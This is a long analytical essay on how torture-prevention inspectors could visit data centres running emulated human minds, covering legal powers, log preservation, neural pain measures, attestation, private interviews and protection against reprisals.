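Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, when it lacks the information to judge whether a provider complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The article sets no notice period, but each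 request must state a deadline and the possible fines, which run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Because the article gives the Commission access to the model but no right to enter the building, the provider would always know about an evaluation in advance.

| Inspectors | Notice | Powers | The notice at a speed ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee | Dates of the country visit, but not the places | Enter, see all information, interview in private | A week is nearly two years |
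| National preventive mechanism | None needed | The same | None |
| European Commission, competition | None to the company | Enter, search, copy, seal, question staff | None |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 24 hours, or 2 hours or less if already on the site | Look, sample, measure, seal, examine records | 100 days, or about 8 days |
| European Commission, AI Act | A deadline in each request | Access to the model and its source code | Two weeks would be almost four years |

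The competition rules best fit a surprise visit to a server. The Optional Protocol gives inspectors the right to enter and to see information, but not to seal a machine or forbid anyone to alter it. State A would have to add those powers in its own law.

### A visit to the data centre in State A

Suppose State A has passed such a law, and two members of its national mechanism arrive one morning with a computing expert and a doctor. The proposal below draws on the treaty, competition inspections and the ordinary handling of digital evidence.

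The inspectors show their credentials to the host's guard, who must let them in without first calling the company that runs the servers. The host controls the doors, the power and the network, and has no obvious reason to protect the company. The company's staff are in another country but will soon hear of the visit. If they hear of it before the inspectors reach the machines, the inspectors lose much of the benefit of surprise.

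To identify the machines, the expert asks for the host's list of those the company rents and for the network connections between them. In the version of the case where emulation has become a thousand times more efficient, 30 instances occupy about 3,000 chips, or 100 chips each. One rack may hold parts of several people, and the operator's software may move work between machines during the day. The inspectors therefore walk along the racks and also record what each machine is doing at a stated moment.

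**Preserving state and logs.** The inspectors then serve an order on both the host and the company, forbidding anyone to delete, edit, restore or transfer an instance or a snapshot, or to change the logs, which are the system's automatic records of what people and programs have done. The instances keep running. The order must allow emergency care, for example if a fault is hurting someone, but an inspector must watch what the engineers do.

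Article 16 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime is a precedent. It requires States to be able to order the rapid preservation of stored computer data for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The convention is meant for criminal investigations, and its drafters were thinking of emails and traffic records. An instance who kept running through a 90-day order would live almost 25 years under it, so any order that restricts her life during a visit would need to be much shorter. The company's staff in State C might ignore State A's order, but the host could block their commands at the network.

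The expert copies the logs, which are small enough to take away, through a read-only connection. She computes a digital fingerprint of each copy and shares it with the company, so that either side can later show whether someone has altered a file.

Copying the people themselves would take about a year over a link of 100 gigabits a second, if each of the 50 instances and snapshots takes up the 8,000 terabytes that the 2008 roadmap assumed. The inspectors would also be making new snapshots, possibly of persons, and storing them where they could not leave, which might make the inspectors' own evidence room a place of detention. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture already allows its delegations to record images of people only with their express consent, and a copy of someone's mind is far more intimate than a photograph. Inspectors should not copy an instance without asking her, and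 they should never run the copy.

**Checking the register.** The inspectors compare the company's register with what they have found. They pick some instances from the register and ask the company to show which machines are running them, which can expose an entry for somebody who is no longer there. They also pick some machines and ask who is on them, which can expose somebody who has no entry. It helps if the company has had to lodge a copy of its register with the mechanism every day, because the inspectors can then see whether the register changed after they arrived.

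Before leaving, the inspectors lift the restrictions, confirm that every instance they paused or slowed is running normally again, and record the time. They may tell the managers their first impressions. The Subcommittee's guidelines advise delegations to keep such remarks general and to mention identifiable people only in exceptional cases and with their consent. An eight-hour visit lasts 33 days for the instances. If the mechanism telephones 16 hours later to ask whether anyone has suffered for talking, more than two months will have passed for them.

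### Why not simply stop the machines?

A police officer who seizes a computer often wants to keep it as it is. Switching off or freezing the company's machines would prevent tampering with the evidence, but that evidence includes the people the visit is supposed to protect.

Cutting the power would be the worst way to freeze the machines. If the last save was an hour old, each instance would lose about four days of her life. Freezing only some of the machines could be worse than freezing all of them. If ten of the 100 chips running an instance stopped, she might stop altogether, or her mind might keep running with parts missing. Nobody knows what that would be like, but it could be more like a brain injury than sleep.

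An orderly pause avoids these dangers. She would feel nothing while it lasted, but it could still harm her. If the inspectors paused her for a day and left the others running, her friends on the server would live 100 days without her. Pausing everyone together would prevent that, and people outside would notice only a day's silence. The larger risk is that no one restarts her. Lawyers could argue about the evidence for years, or the company could go bankrupt, and while paused she could not ask anyone to hurry.

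Pausing an instance can still be the kindest thing to do if inspectors find her in agony and the engineer who could help is not answering, because every minute they wait is more than an hour and a half for her. They should be able to pause her at once, provided that a named official must restart her safely by a fixed time.

Slowing the machines might often be better than stopping them. At a speed ratio of 1, an hour's argument with the company lasts one hour for an instance instead of four days. She might not notice the change, because her simulated surroundings would slow down with her. The same mistreatment would take 100 times as long by the inspectors' clock, which would give them time to step in before much of it had happened. The inspectors could slow the machines only if the software allowed it and the operator or the host cooperated, so a licensing rule in State A would have to require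 a safe way to slow every instance.

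## What records and internal readings would show

The logs that the inspectors copy in State A would show what the company's software and engineers did. Prison inspectors already rely on such records. According to the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture's *Privacy notice*, the committee's delegations take most of the data they need from registers, databases and documents at the place they visit. They sometimes also approach the people concerned, for example to confirm what they found elsewhere.

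### Checking one record against another

A custody register lists arrivals and releases, a use-of-force register lists each time guards restrained somebody, and a medical file records what the nurse found. If the file describes a broken wrist and the use-of-force register has no entry for that week, the inspectors can ask the governor to explain the discrepancy. A doctor on the delegation can also compare the file with the injury itself. CCTV may show an empty corridor on a night when, according to the register, an officer looked into every cell every 15 minutes. DIGNITY's *Health Monitoring Manual*, a guide to monitoring health care in prisons, calls such comparisons triangulation.

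Cross-checking records is harder on a server than in a physical place of detention, where a nurse's notes, a guard's log and camera footage can contradict one another. The company writes nearly all the server's logs, so a single engineer could make them agree. The most useful outside record is probably the host's billing meter, which the host has little reason to falsify.

Suppose the company's log shows that one instance ran for 24 hours at a speed ratio of 100 without a break. She should have lived 100 days, but her own counter of simulated time has advanced by only 93. Either someone paused her for about an hour and 40 minutes, or someone let her live the full 100 days and at some point reset her to her state a week earlier. The host's meter would show about 22 hours and 20 minutes of computing if she was paused, and the full 24 hours if she was reset.

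If the meter shows 24 hours, a week of her life is missing from her memory. The inspectors cannot tell what happened in that week. A prosecutor would have to find out, but the inspectors' job is prevention, so they only need to know that an engineer can erase a week without leaving a record. They could recommend that every reset require a second person's approval and a written reason.

### What each log could reveal

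The table below pairs seven kinds of server log with their nearest equivalents in a prison. The pairings are inferences, since no operator keeps such logs yet.

| Server log | Nearest prison record | Risk it could reveal | How the operator could leave it incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts, pauses and restarts | Custody register | Pauses as punishment | Running a copy on a machine outside the logging system |
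| Speed settings | None | Isolation from people who live more slowly | Recording a daily average, which can hide a short burst |
| Sensory input | CCTV | Endless repetition, emptiness or pain | Recording a label such as "flat, morning" instead of the scene |
| Contact with others | Visitor book and telephone records | Isolation | Counting scripted characters as company |
| Edits to memory or personality | Medication chart | Forced editing | Filing an edit as a software update |
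| Resets | None | Endless repetition, loss of evidence | Deleting her and starting a "new" instance from an old snapshot |
| Deletions | File on a death in custody | Removal of a witness | Deleting her logs along with her |

Some risks appear only when inspectors read several logs together. If the company reset an instance to the same Monday morning every six minutes, she would live through 240 ten-hour Mondays a day, and each would feel like the first. The run log might show nothing unusual, and the contact log would show a busy day. Inspectors would find the repetition in the record of resets, or in a sensory log that recorded the same sunrise 240 times.

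Inspectors have to allow for an instance's speed when they judge how much contact she has with people outside. If she runs at 100 times human speed and her sister takes five minutes to reply to a message, she waits more than eight hours. Twenty such exchanges a day amount to one every five days for her. A daily average is also a poor guide to speed, because an average ratio of 100 could include an hour at 1,000, during which she lived through nearly six weeks.

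An operator may also have an honest reason for keeping incomplete logs. High-definition video takes up roughly a megabyte a second, so recording everything the company's 30 instances saw and heard would produce about 2.6 terabytes a day. The company could save space by storing the settings that generated the simulated surroundings, together with each instance's movements. Inspectors could then recreate a scene without recreating the person who was in it.

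Unrecorded edits are harder to find. In principle, an expert could calculate from a saved state what the next moment should have been and compare that with what the company saved. A mismatch would suggest that somebody had changed the instance from outside. But to check a whole day, the expert would have to run a second copy of the emulated person through it, which would create another person who suffered whatever the first one had.

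Deleting an instance against her will is the closest equivalent on a server to a death in custody. *Incident management and independent investigations*, by Penal Reform International and the Association for the Prevention of Torture, advises prisons to keep all documents about a detainee who has died, including medical files, and other possible evidence such as CCTV. An operator could keep a deleted instance's logs. Keeping her last saved state would be more troubling, because it may be a person. If she had asked the operator to delete her, keeping it would also go against her request.

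Logs are harder to alter afterwards if each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changes or removes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The company would send the newest fingerprint to the national mechanism every few minutes, which would prevent the company from rebuilding the whole chain unnoticed. This does not reveal events that nobody logged.

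### Measuring pain in a human brain

Even a complete set of logs would not establish how an instance felt. Inspectors might be able to check more directly by reading the emulation's memory, which stores the state of every simulated neuron. But they would have to know which patterns of activity accompany suffering, and the best evidence for that comes from scans of living people.

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, developed a measure that many later researchers have tested. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity and divides the brain into small cubes. Twenty healthy volunteers felt heat on the left forearm, ranging from harmless warmth to pain, and rated it. A machine-learning program then gave each cube a weight *w*, so that adding up the activity *x*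 of all the cubes, each multiplied by its weight, predicted the ratings:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

A score above a threshold counted as pain. In this first group, the signature recognised at least 94% of the painful cases (its sensitivity) and correctly left at least 94% of the painless cases unflagged (its specificity). The researchers used a different scanner for 33 new volunteers and had to set the threshold again. Both figures were 93% in this group. When the researchers compared two conditions in the same person, the signature picked out the painful one every time.

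The four studies had 114 participants in all. The third included 40 people who had recently gone through a romantic breakup and still felt rejected. They looked at a photograph of their former partner in some trials and felt painful heat in others. The signature distinguished the heat from the photograph with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 73%. In the fourth study, an opioid painkiller substantially reduced the response in 21 people.

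Wager and colleagues were right to want a measure of bodily pain that responded little to heartbreak. The same selectivity would be a serious limitation when inspecting a server, because the Convention against Torture covers mental suffering as well as physical pain, and isolation or endless repetition would probably cause mostly mental suffering.

*Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports a broader test on data from 18 studies, six on pain and twelve on negative emotion or mental control. The signature's sensitivity was 73%, its specificity 92% and its overall accuracy 86%. If a measure worked this well on emulations, and three of the company's 30 instances were in pain, inspectors could expect it to flag about two of the three and about two of the other 27. These flags would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, but they could help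 the inspectors decide whom to see first.

Some researchers doubt that brain responses of this kind have much to do with pain. In *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) scanned two people who cannot feel pain. According to Health Imaging, the researchers pricked them and four other volunteers with a pin. The four rated the pain at 3.2 out of 10 on average and the two felt none, yet the brain regions known as the pain matrix responded in both groups. One explanation, set out in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, is that much of this activity occurs whenever something catches a person's attention. Sounds and touches that are as striking as a painful stimulus produce very similar responses.

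Wager replied in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* that Salomons's team had not isolated the pain-related part of the activity. He argued that certain patterns of activity within the regions are specific to pain, even though the regions themselves may not be. The 18-study test gives him some support, but it does not show that the signature measures what people feel. A June 2026 review, *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, reports that felt intensity does not necessarily rise with the strength of the response in these regions.

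In a study of 392 people, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024, *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*) put the same inert cream on two patches of skin and told participants that it was a painkiller on one patch and had no effect on the other. Participants rated heat pain about 30% lower with the supposed painkiller, but the signature did not change. A second brain measure, which reflects expectation and other higher-level influences, fell. If an operator convinced an instance that her work did not hurt, her reports and her readings might diverge in the same way, and inspectors would not know which to rely on.

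People also differ greatly in their sensitivity to pain. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 1,046 people. Among 399 of them, average ratings of the same laser pulse ranged from 0.8 to 9.9 out of 10. The paper's model predicted people's sensitivity with correlations between 0.20 and 0.56, so it explained between 4% and 31% of the differences.

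Brain recordings are better at tracking changes in one person's pain than at comparing pain between people. In *Neural encoding of pain is robust within but unstable between individuals*, Tiemann, Bott and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 161 people in Munich, twice, about a month apart, then tested the patterns they found on data from 111 people in Beijing. The patterns that tracked changes within one person held there too, but those that separated more sensitive people from less sensitive ones explained almost nothing. The patterns that held explained only about a tenth of the moment-to-moment variation.

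### Reading every simulated neuron

The weakness is partly due to the instruments. Each cube in an fMRI scan contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells or more, and the scan measures blood flow, which responds seconds after the cells fire. Tiemann and colleagues list the coarse resolution of scalp recordings and the noise in single trials among the possible reasons for their modest results. In an emulation, inspectors could read every cell at every simulated millisecond for as long as they liked, so they could probably find much finer patterns than any scanner can.

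However, someone would still have to find out what the patterns mean. The weights in Wager and colleagues' signature apply to blood oxygen levels, and an emulation might have no simulated blood. Even in humans, scores on the signature can depend on the kind of pain. *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* found that heat and pressure meant to produce the same pain ratings produced different scores.

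Researchers would therefore have to calibrate a new measure by taking internal readings from emulated persons while they reported how they felt. Wager and colleagues had to hurt volunteers to calibrate theirs, with an ethics board's approval and the volunteers' written consent. It would be hard to justify doing the same to detainees. The donors could instead take ordinary pain tests before their scans. Tests on five donors would roughly calibrate the measure for the company's 50 instances and snapshots, but the calibration would become less reliable as each instance changed over the years.

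If an instance had been miserable since the company first started her, her readings might never look abnormal when compared with her own earlier ones. Comparing them with her donor's, or with those of another instance from the same donor, could show that something was wrong.

A thought experiment by David Chalmers also gives a reason to expect human patterns to carry over. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If the person's experience changed greatly, she would not notice, because everything that produces her judgements and reports would work as before. Chalmers finds that implausible and concludes that her experience would stay much the same. If he is right, an emulation that works like an ordinary human brain probably suffers in states like those in which a human suffers. The argument gives much less support once engineers have changed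 how the emulated brain works.

The company might edit an instance in a way that improves her readings but not how she feels. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala, three regions that scientists have associated with the suffering in pain. The patient still felt pain fully, and at times excessively. An engineer who suppressed the same regions in an instance might lower her pain score without reducing her suffering. If the law set a maximum score, operators would have a reason to look for such edits. Inspectors should therefore treat an edit to anything their measure relies on as a warning sign, whatever the score.

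### What encryption hides and attestation proves

None of this is possible unless inspectors can read the memory or trust a tool that reads it for them. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a cable, but the computer decodes the data before working on it. Encryption in use keeps the data unreadable to outsiders during the calculation as well. If a technician working for the host in State A copies the memory of a chip that is running part of an instance, he gets only meaningless numbers. This protects the emulated person from a curious technician or a thief, but it also prevents inspectors who have only the host's help from reading the memory.

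State A could require the company to give inspectors a key. Anyone who stole a key to everything could read 30 minds, so a separate key for the logs would be safer. With the logs, inspectors could answer most of the questions in the table above.

Secure hardware is the usual way to keep data private while a computer works on it. The chip decodes the data only inside a sealed area that the rest of the machine cannot reach. It blocks the host's administrator from altering an instance's memory, although he can still cut the power. The seal would not protect the instance from the company, because the company wrote the program inside it. State A could address this by licensing only programs that cannot edit anyone without adding an entry to the log. Researchers have also defeated several designs by physically tampering with the machine, which in this case is in the host's building.

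Attestation lets an inspector check which program a chip has loaded. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program while loading it. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip returns the number and the fingerprint, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. She checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program her experts have already examined. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old answer.

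If all 100 chips that run one instance return the right fingerprint and the hardware is sound, the inspector knows that the chips are running the examined program and that it logs every edit. She still does not know whether the instance is well. The approved program could be showing the instance an empty white room, because the room is data that the program uses and the fingerprint covers only the program. If one chip returned the wrong fingerprint, it might be sending pain signals to the other 99. Attestation would also reveal nothing about a machine that the inspector did not know to check.

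### More intrusive than any cell search

A guard who searches a cell may find a letter or a hidden telephone, but someone who reads an instance's whole mind could find what she thinks of the engineers, what she told her lawyer and what she plans to tell the inspectors. They could also find the donor's memories up to the scan, including the secrets of friends and relatives who never consented.

In *Coercion without contact*, a 2026 editorial in the *Torture Journal*, Perez-Sales calls coercive brain reading a direct attack on mental privacy. He writes about interrogation but adds that detention makes genuinely voluntary consent impossible, even when the stated purpose is only assessment. An instance might agree to a reading because she feared the company or because an engineer had edited her to be agreeable, and she might refuse for equally bad reasons.

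He also warns that interrogators can use live monitoring to learn when a person is most vulnerable. A cruel operator could likewise use a pain meter that the State installed for inspectors to learn exactly what hurts. The readings should therefore go only to the inspectors. It would be safer still to keep the meter off between visits unless there is a strong reason to run it.

The Optional Protocol offers only partial protection, since it requires consent for inspectors to publish personal data but not to read them. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture has a similar publication rule in its own convention, and its data practice provides some of the missing protection. The Committee looks only at personal data essential to its work, allows only its members, experts and secretariat to see them, and generally puts only anonymised data in its reports. It usually destroys personal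 data six months to a year after a visit.

Inspectors could apply most of this to a server, with some changes. An instance would experience six months to a year as 50 to 100 years, so inspectors should delete readings within hours or days. Removing names would also do little to protect an instance. If a report mentioned that she was copied from a retired teacher, and only one of the five donors had taught, the company would need to check only that donor's copies to identify her.

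A program could also calculate a score inside the sealed area, give the inspector the number and erase everything else. With attestation, she and the instance's lawyer could both check that the program did only this. The inspector would learn whether the score had risen since last month without seeing any of the instance's thoughts.

Inspectors would not need an internal reading to answer most preventive questions. Whether an engineer can edit someone without asking her, or leave her alone for what she experiences as a year, depends on the software, the staff and the rules, all of which inspectors can examine directly. A reading is easiest to defend when an instance is running but does not respond to anyone, much as a doctor may examine an unconscious patient. If the reading suggested severe pain, inspectors could ask for immediate help for her without knowing who or what had caused it.

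## Private interviews with emulated persons

A pain score might show that something is wrong with an instance, but she may be the only one who can tell inspectors what it is. The Optional Protocol (Centre for International Law copy) lets inspectors talk to her "without witnesses". A prison governor can provide that privacy by sending the guards out of earshot, but sending staff away may not be enough in the data centre in State A, where the company runs the simulated room, the instance's hearing and the instance herself.

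### How monitors interview people in prison

The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *The Selection of Persons to Interview* (2009) describes private interviews as a fundamental part of preventive visits. They give monitors first-hand information and let detainees describe their own experience. Monitors use this information mainly to find faults in the system, and keep it separate from legal work on individual complaints. If several detainees independently say that nobody answers the bell at night, monitors can ask to see the night rota.

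If the authorities chose the interviewees, monitors might meet only contented prisoners. The Association for the Prevention of Torture advises monitors to combine several ways of choosing whom to interview. They can pick every tenth name on the list and include groups such as recent arrivals or people serving life sentences. They can also follow up oddities in the registers and listen to anyone who asks to talk. If they are worried about one prisoner, they should interview others before and after her for about as long, so that she does not stand out. People who have been released or transferred are often more candid.

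Some monitoring bodies think they need to interview 5%, 10% or even 20% of the people in a place. Twenty percent of the company's 30 instances would be six. In very small places, such as a police station with a few cells, the association recommends interviewing everyone or no one, because staff can more easily punish those who talked if only a few did. That rule would also suit the company's machines. Thirty half-hour interviews take 15 hours, so four pairs of interviewers could finish in about four hours.

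Before an interview, monitors explain the risks and ask whether the detainee has any reason not to talk. Afterwards, they must not let staff see that they have learnt something, even through body language. They test what they heard by carefully raising the subject with other people, which also protects the first source because staff can't tell who mentioned it. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture's *Analytical assessment tool for national preventive mechanisms* likewise calls for national inspectors to cross-check their observations and have clear rules for protecting sources. OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, adds that no law should compel them to reveal those sources. If the danger to detainees is unacceptable and monitors cannot control it, they may have to decide against interviewing anyone.

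### What "without witnesses" would require

Monitors should hold interviews out of hearing and, as far as possible, out of sight of both staff and other detainees, according to the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Mitigating the risks of Sanctions related to Detention Monitoring* (2012). Encrypting the line between the inspector and the emulated person would stop the server's host from listening, but not the company running the emulation, because its program has to decode the inspector's words before the emulated person can hear them. The company could also read the emulated person's thoughts, including what she had decided not to say.

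The same program would turn her answers into sound for the inspector and could change them on the way, as an interpreter who works for the prison could. The treaty allows a translator, but inspectors should supply their own, which here would mean software that their experts have examined. The log of everything an instance sees and hears could also expose the interview, since it would contain all of it. The entries for that half hour should be readable only with a key that the national mechanism holds.

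The instance would remember the interview, so a company that can read her memory could later learn what she said, even if it could not listen at the time. A guard can threaten a prisoner into revealing what she told the inspectors, but he cannot read her memory. The approved software would therefore have to block the company's access to the instance's memory after the inspectors leave, for as long as she might be at risk.

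If she runs 100 times faster than the inspectors, a question that takes them ten seconds to ask lasts almost 17 minutes for her, so they would have to slow her to their own speed. If they slowed only her, the other 29 instances would notice her absence, because a half-hour interview would last two days for them. The inspectors should therefore slow all 30 together.

An emulated person would also need a reason to believe that the inspectors are real. Bradley and Saad's fictional company, OpenMind, repeatedly makes Emma think she has escaped into the real world. It also gives her copies what look like chances to blow the whistle, then edits out the choices it dislikes. An instance with such a past could reasonably take a friendly inspector for another test. The company could simulate a badge and read any password she had memorised, so neither would prove that an inspector was real. Inspectors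 could earn some trust over time by promising a change and making sure that it happens, although a patient operator could imitate that too.

### Where to hold the interview

The inspectors could talk to the instance on the company's machines, move her to their own, or copy her and talk to the copy. No inspectorate has tried any of these, so the comparison below is inferred from how computers store and run programs.

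| Arrangement | Who can listen | Who can alter the speaker | What happens to her afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | The company, unless approved software keeps it out | The company, before, during and after the interview | She carries on and remembers the interview |
| Moved to the inspectors' machines | The inspectors, and later the company if it can read her memory | The company before and after, the inspectors during | She goes back, unless she refuses |
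| Copied to the inspectors' machines | The inspectors | The company before the copying, the inspectors afterwards | The original carries on without any memory of the interview, and someone must decide what happens to the copy |

An interview in place is closest to an ordinary prison interview and disturbs the instance least. If attestation confirms that an approved program is running, and that program blocks the company's access, the interview could be about as private as one in a cell. Otherwise, the inspectors should assume that the company hears everything and should not ask questions whose answers could endanger her. They could still ask about her daily routine, as monitors sometimes do in group interviews.

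Inspectors could control who listens by moving the emulated person to their own machines. But even after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the 100 chips that one person needs would draw about 70 kilowatts, so the national mechanism would need a small data centre of its own. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second, transferring her 8,000 terabytes could take more than a week, while her friends on the server, running faster than real time, lived about two years without her. If her size had also shrunk a thousandfold, the transfer would take about 11 minutes.

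If the company secretly kept the original after sending her, it could restart the original after the visit and discard the person who had talked to the inspectors. The original would then honestly say that no interview had taken place. To prevent this, the inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the interviewed person's state when they send her back and check that the company restarts exactly that state.

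The instance might also ask to stay on the inspectors' machines. The Optional Protocol gives inspectors no power to release anyone. A prisoner who begs a visitor to take her along has to remain in her cell, but the instance has already been moved, and the inspectors would have to send her back to the people she had complained about. Before the move, they should tell her whether she can stay and ask a court what to do if she refuses to return.

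The argument for interviewing a copy of an emulated person is that it protects the original. She keeps running and never learns what the copy said, so her memory holds no record of the interview for the company to find. If the inspectors copied all 30 instances, the company would not know whose copy had complained.

However, the copy is another person. She wakes on the inspectors' machine with all the original's memories and fears, and her life is her own from then on. Deleting her after the interview would kill a witness. Sending her back would put one more person in the company's power, and she would remember everything she had said. Keeping her would make the inspectors responsible for housing her, perhaps for centuries of her time, and if she could not leave, they would be detaining her. Interviewing copies of all 30 instances would create 30 such people in an afternoon.

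Inspectors should not interview a copy for half an hour and then delete her, even though this method offers the best secrecy, because the copy's own claims are too strong. Bradley and Saad treat the deleted copies of Emma as distinct persons, and argue that destroying a person normally wrongs her seriously. One could object that the copy loses little, since the original still has all her earlier memories. But deletion is worse than a sedative that makes a patient forget half an hour, because the patient wakes up afterwards. The original's consent does not settle the matter, since after half an hour of talking the copy may want to live.

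### Witnesses prepared to reassure

An operator has more ways to arrange a reassuring interview than a prison governor has. Bradley and Saad observe that OpenMind has an incentive to prevent Emma from appearing to suffer, rather than from suffering. A company with that incentive could give inspectors a different instance to interview, delete the witness's memories of abuse, or edit her until she was content.

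Suppose the inspectors ask for number 17, whom the company has mistreated, and the company presents a well-treated instance from the same donor. On average, six of the 30 instances come from each donor. Instances from the same donor could have the same face and voice and would remember the same childhood, so questions about the donor's life would not expose the switch. The inspectors would have to ask about what happened after the instances separated, and could compare her answers with the logs and with other instances' memories of number 17. They could also choose a machine instead of a number and talk to whoever is running on it.

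If the company reset an instance to her state before the abuse, her friends might still remember what she had told them about it. The company could restore all 30 instances to the same earlier day, which would make their stories agree, but clients who had dealt with them since that day would remember conversations the instances did not. Inspectors could interview those clients and the donors' families.

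An edited personality is the hardest deception to detect, because a contented instance may have no missing memories and no complaint. Inspectors could compare the instance with others from the same donor. If five of them dread deletion and the sixth laughs about it, the inspectors have a reason to look for an edit. If all six laugh, the inspectors could ask the donor how he would feel. But an instance who had lived for a century since the scan might have changed for ordinary reasons, so a difference would justify further questions, not an accusation.

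Random selection protects against all three deceptions as long as the register is complete and the company cannot prepare everyone. If the company mistreats five of its 30 instances and the inspectors interview three at random, they have a 43% chance of meeting at least one of the five. With six interviews the chance is 70%, and with all 30 it is certain. The Association for the Prevention of Torture points out that random selection normally means telling the authorities whom the team wants to see. The inspectors should therefore make the selection only after they have slowed the machines and forbidden edits, so that the company has no time to coach the people chosen.

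If the company left the five out of its register, even 30 interviews from the list would miss them all. Comparing the listed instances with one another would not reveal the five if the company had kept the two groups apart, and the logs would look consistent if the company had written them to match the false register. Inspectors would need checks that do not start from the list, which could include choosing machines at random, comparing the host's bills with the declared work and questioning former staff. They could also ask listed instances whether they had ever met someone who was no longer there.

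### Punishment for talking

Articles 15 and 21 forbid any "authority or official" to punish people for talking to inspectors. The company's engineers are not officials, but State A would breach the rule if it tolerated their punishing an instance, so it would have to make such punishment illegal. The articles also provide that nobody who has given information may be "otherwise prejudiced in any way", and do not specify by whom. The protection covers false information as well as true, so it would extend to an instance whose altered memories led her to accuse an innocent engineer.

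*Policy of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2016) sets out how the UN Subcommittee responds to reprisals. One member serves as rapporteur on reprisals, and each delegation names a member to watch for them during its visit. Before the visit, the Subcommittee looks for evidence of earlier reprisals in the country. If someone seems to be at risk during the visit, the delegation can raise the matter with the government, return to the place or ask national inspectors to follow up. The rapporteur stays in contact with the person and considers whether acting could make things worse. The State must investigate, bring those responsible to justice and provide a remedy.

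The policy describes reprisals as a frequent problem but names no victims or countries. The 2017 visit to Rwanda, suspended after the government made confidential interviews impossible, is a documented case of this danger. Suspension is the strongest step a delegation can take during a visit under the policy. It protects people who have not yet talked to the delegation, but those who have talked remain in custody, where they can still face reprisals.

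The Association for the Prevention of Torture lists forms of punishment including beatings, isolation, distant transfers, forced medication and, occasionally, death. In a prison, bruises, a new address or a death certificate might alert a returning inspector. An operator could do something similar to each of these to an emulated witness with a few commands, and much of it would leave no trace in her. It could delete her and start another instance under her number, or punish her for a year of her subjective time and then reset her to the day after the interview.

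The company could also leave the witness alone and punish a copy of her on a hidden machine. The inspectors would find the witness in good health at their next visit. The copy would remember talking to them, although in a sense she never did. It is uncertain whether article 15 protects the copy as someone who gave information, but excluding her would defeat the article's purpose. The company might also show the witness what was happening to her copy. Prisons sometimes punish detainees' relatives in a comparable way, for example by banning their visits, and the association describes how this silences families.

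### Staying in contact

According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture, monitors best protect the people they have interviewed by returning often. For an instance running 100 times faster than real time, a visit the following week would come almost two years later. An hourly call from the national preventive mechanism would reach her about every four days of her time, and software could make most of the calls. The calls should go to all 30 instances, since calling only those interviewed would reveal who had talked.

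The company could have another instance answer the inspector's follow-up call. To make this harder, the inspector could agree on a random word with each instance at the end of the interview. A substitute would not know the word, and neither would an instance whom the company had since reset to the day before the visit. The company could get around the check by copying the word from the interviewed instance's memory into another's, but that would take more skill than a reset. The check would not reveal whether the company was punishing a copy elsewhere.

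Instances also need a way to contact the inspectors. Advice to a national mechanism, collected in the online Atlas of Torture, a set of documents on torture prevention, recommends giving interviewees a leaflet with contact details and telling them that they can report reprisals. The company running a server could delete both the leaflet and the instance's memory of reading it. The approved software would therefore have to keep a line to the mechanism open and record any attempt to close it.

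The association also proposes that judges approve disciplinary sanctions against detainees, and that no sanction take effect until the case is over. State A could apply this rule to deleting, resetting, transferring or editing an instance. It would need exceptions for emergencies and for changes the instance freely requested. As with the calls, the rule should cover all 30 instances, not only those who gave interviews.

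### Whether edited testimony is worth hearing

An engineer can rewrite what an instance remembers and how she feels about it, so anything she says might be the operator's work. Prison monitors rarely have perfect witnesses either. Some prisoners are too frightened to talk, others repeat what an officer told them to say, and some are heavily medicated. Monitors compare this testimony with other accounts and with records to find risks that the institution could remove, and they do not have to convict anyone on it.

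That answer is only partly convincing. A frightened prisoner may hesitate or contradict herself, and a prison governor cannot make 30 mistreated people sincerely happy overnight. An operator with good enough editing tools might be able to do that to emulated persons. If the operator controlled every witness and every record, interviews would add almost nothing.

In less extreme cases, complaints would usually be stronger evidence than reassurance, because an operator has little reason to plant a complaint against itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in ten well-treated instances would complain, and that six in ten mistreated ones would if the company had not edited them. If the company had silenced half of the mistreated instances, three in ten of all mistreated instances would still complain. A complaint would then triple the odds that an instance was being mistreated, while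 a report of contentment would lower them by only about a fifth. Complaints would lose this advantage if the company silenced everyone it mistreated.

An instance can also tell inspectors things that do not depend on how she feels. They could ask her how she would request a transfer, then send the request with her and see whether anyone answers. If she says she can call a lawyer at any time, they could ask her to call one while they wait.

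## What happens after a visit and how much visits prevent

Suppose inspectors from the national mechanism found that a single engineer at the data centre in State A can reset an instance without anyone's approval, and that the 30 instances there cannot call a lawyer. The Optional Protocol gives the inspectors no power to order the company to change either. They send recommendations to the authorities, which under article 22 must examine them and discuss with the mechanism how to carry them out. Article 23 requires the State to publish the mechanism's annual report, so at least a summary of the findings should reach the public.

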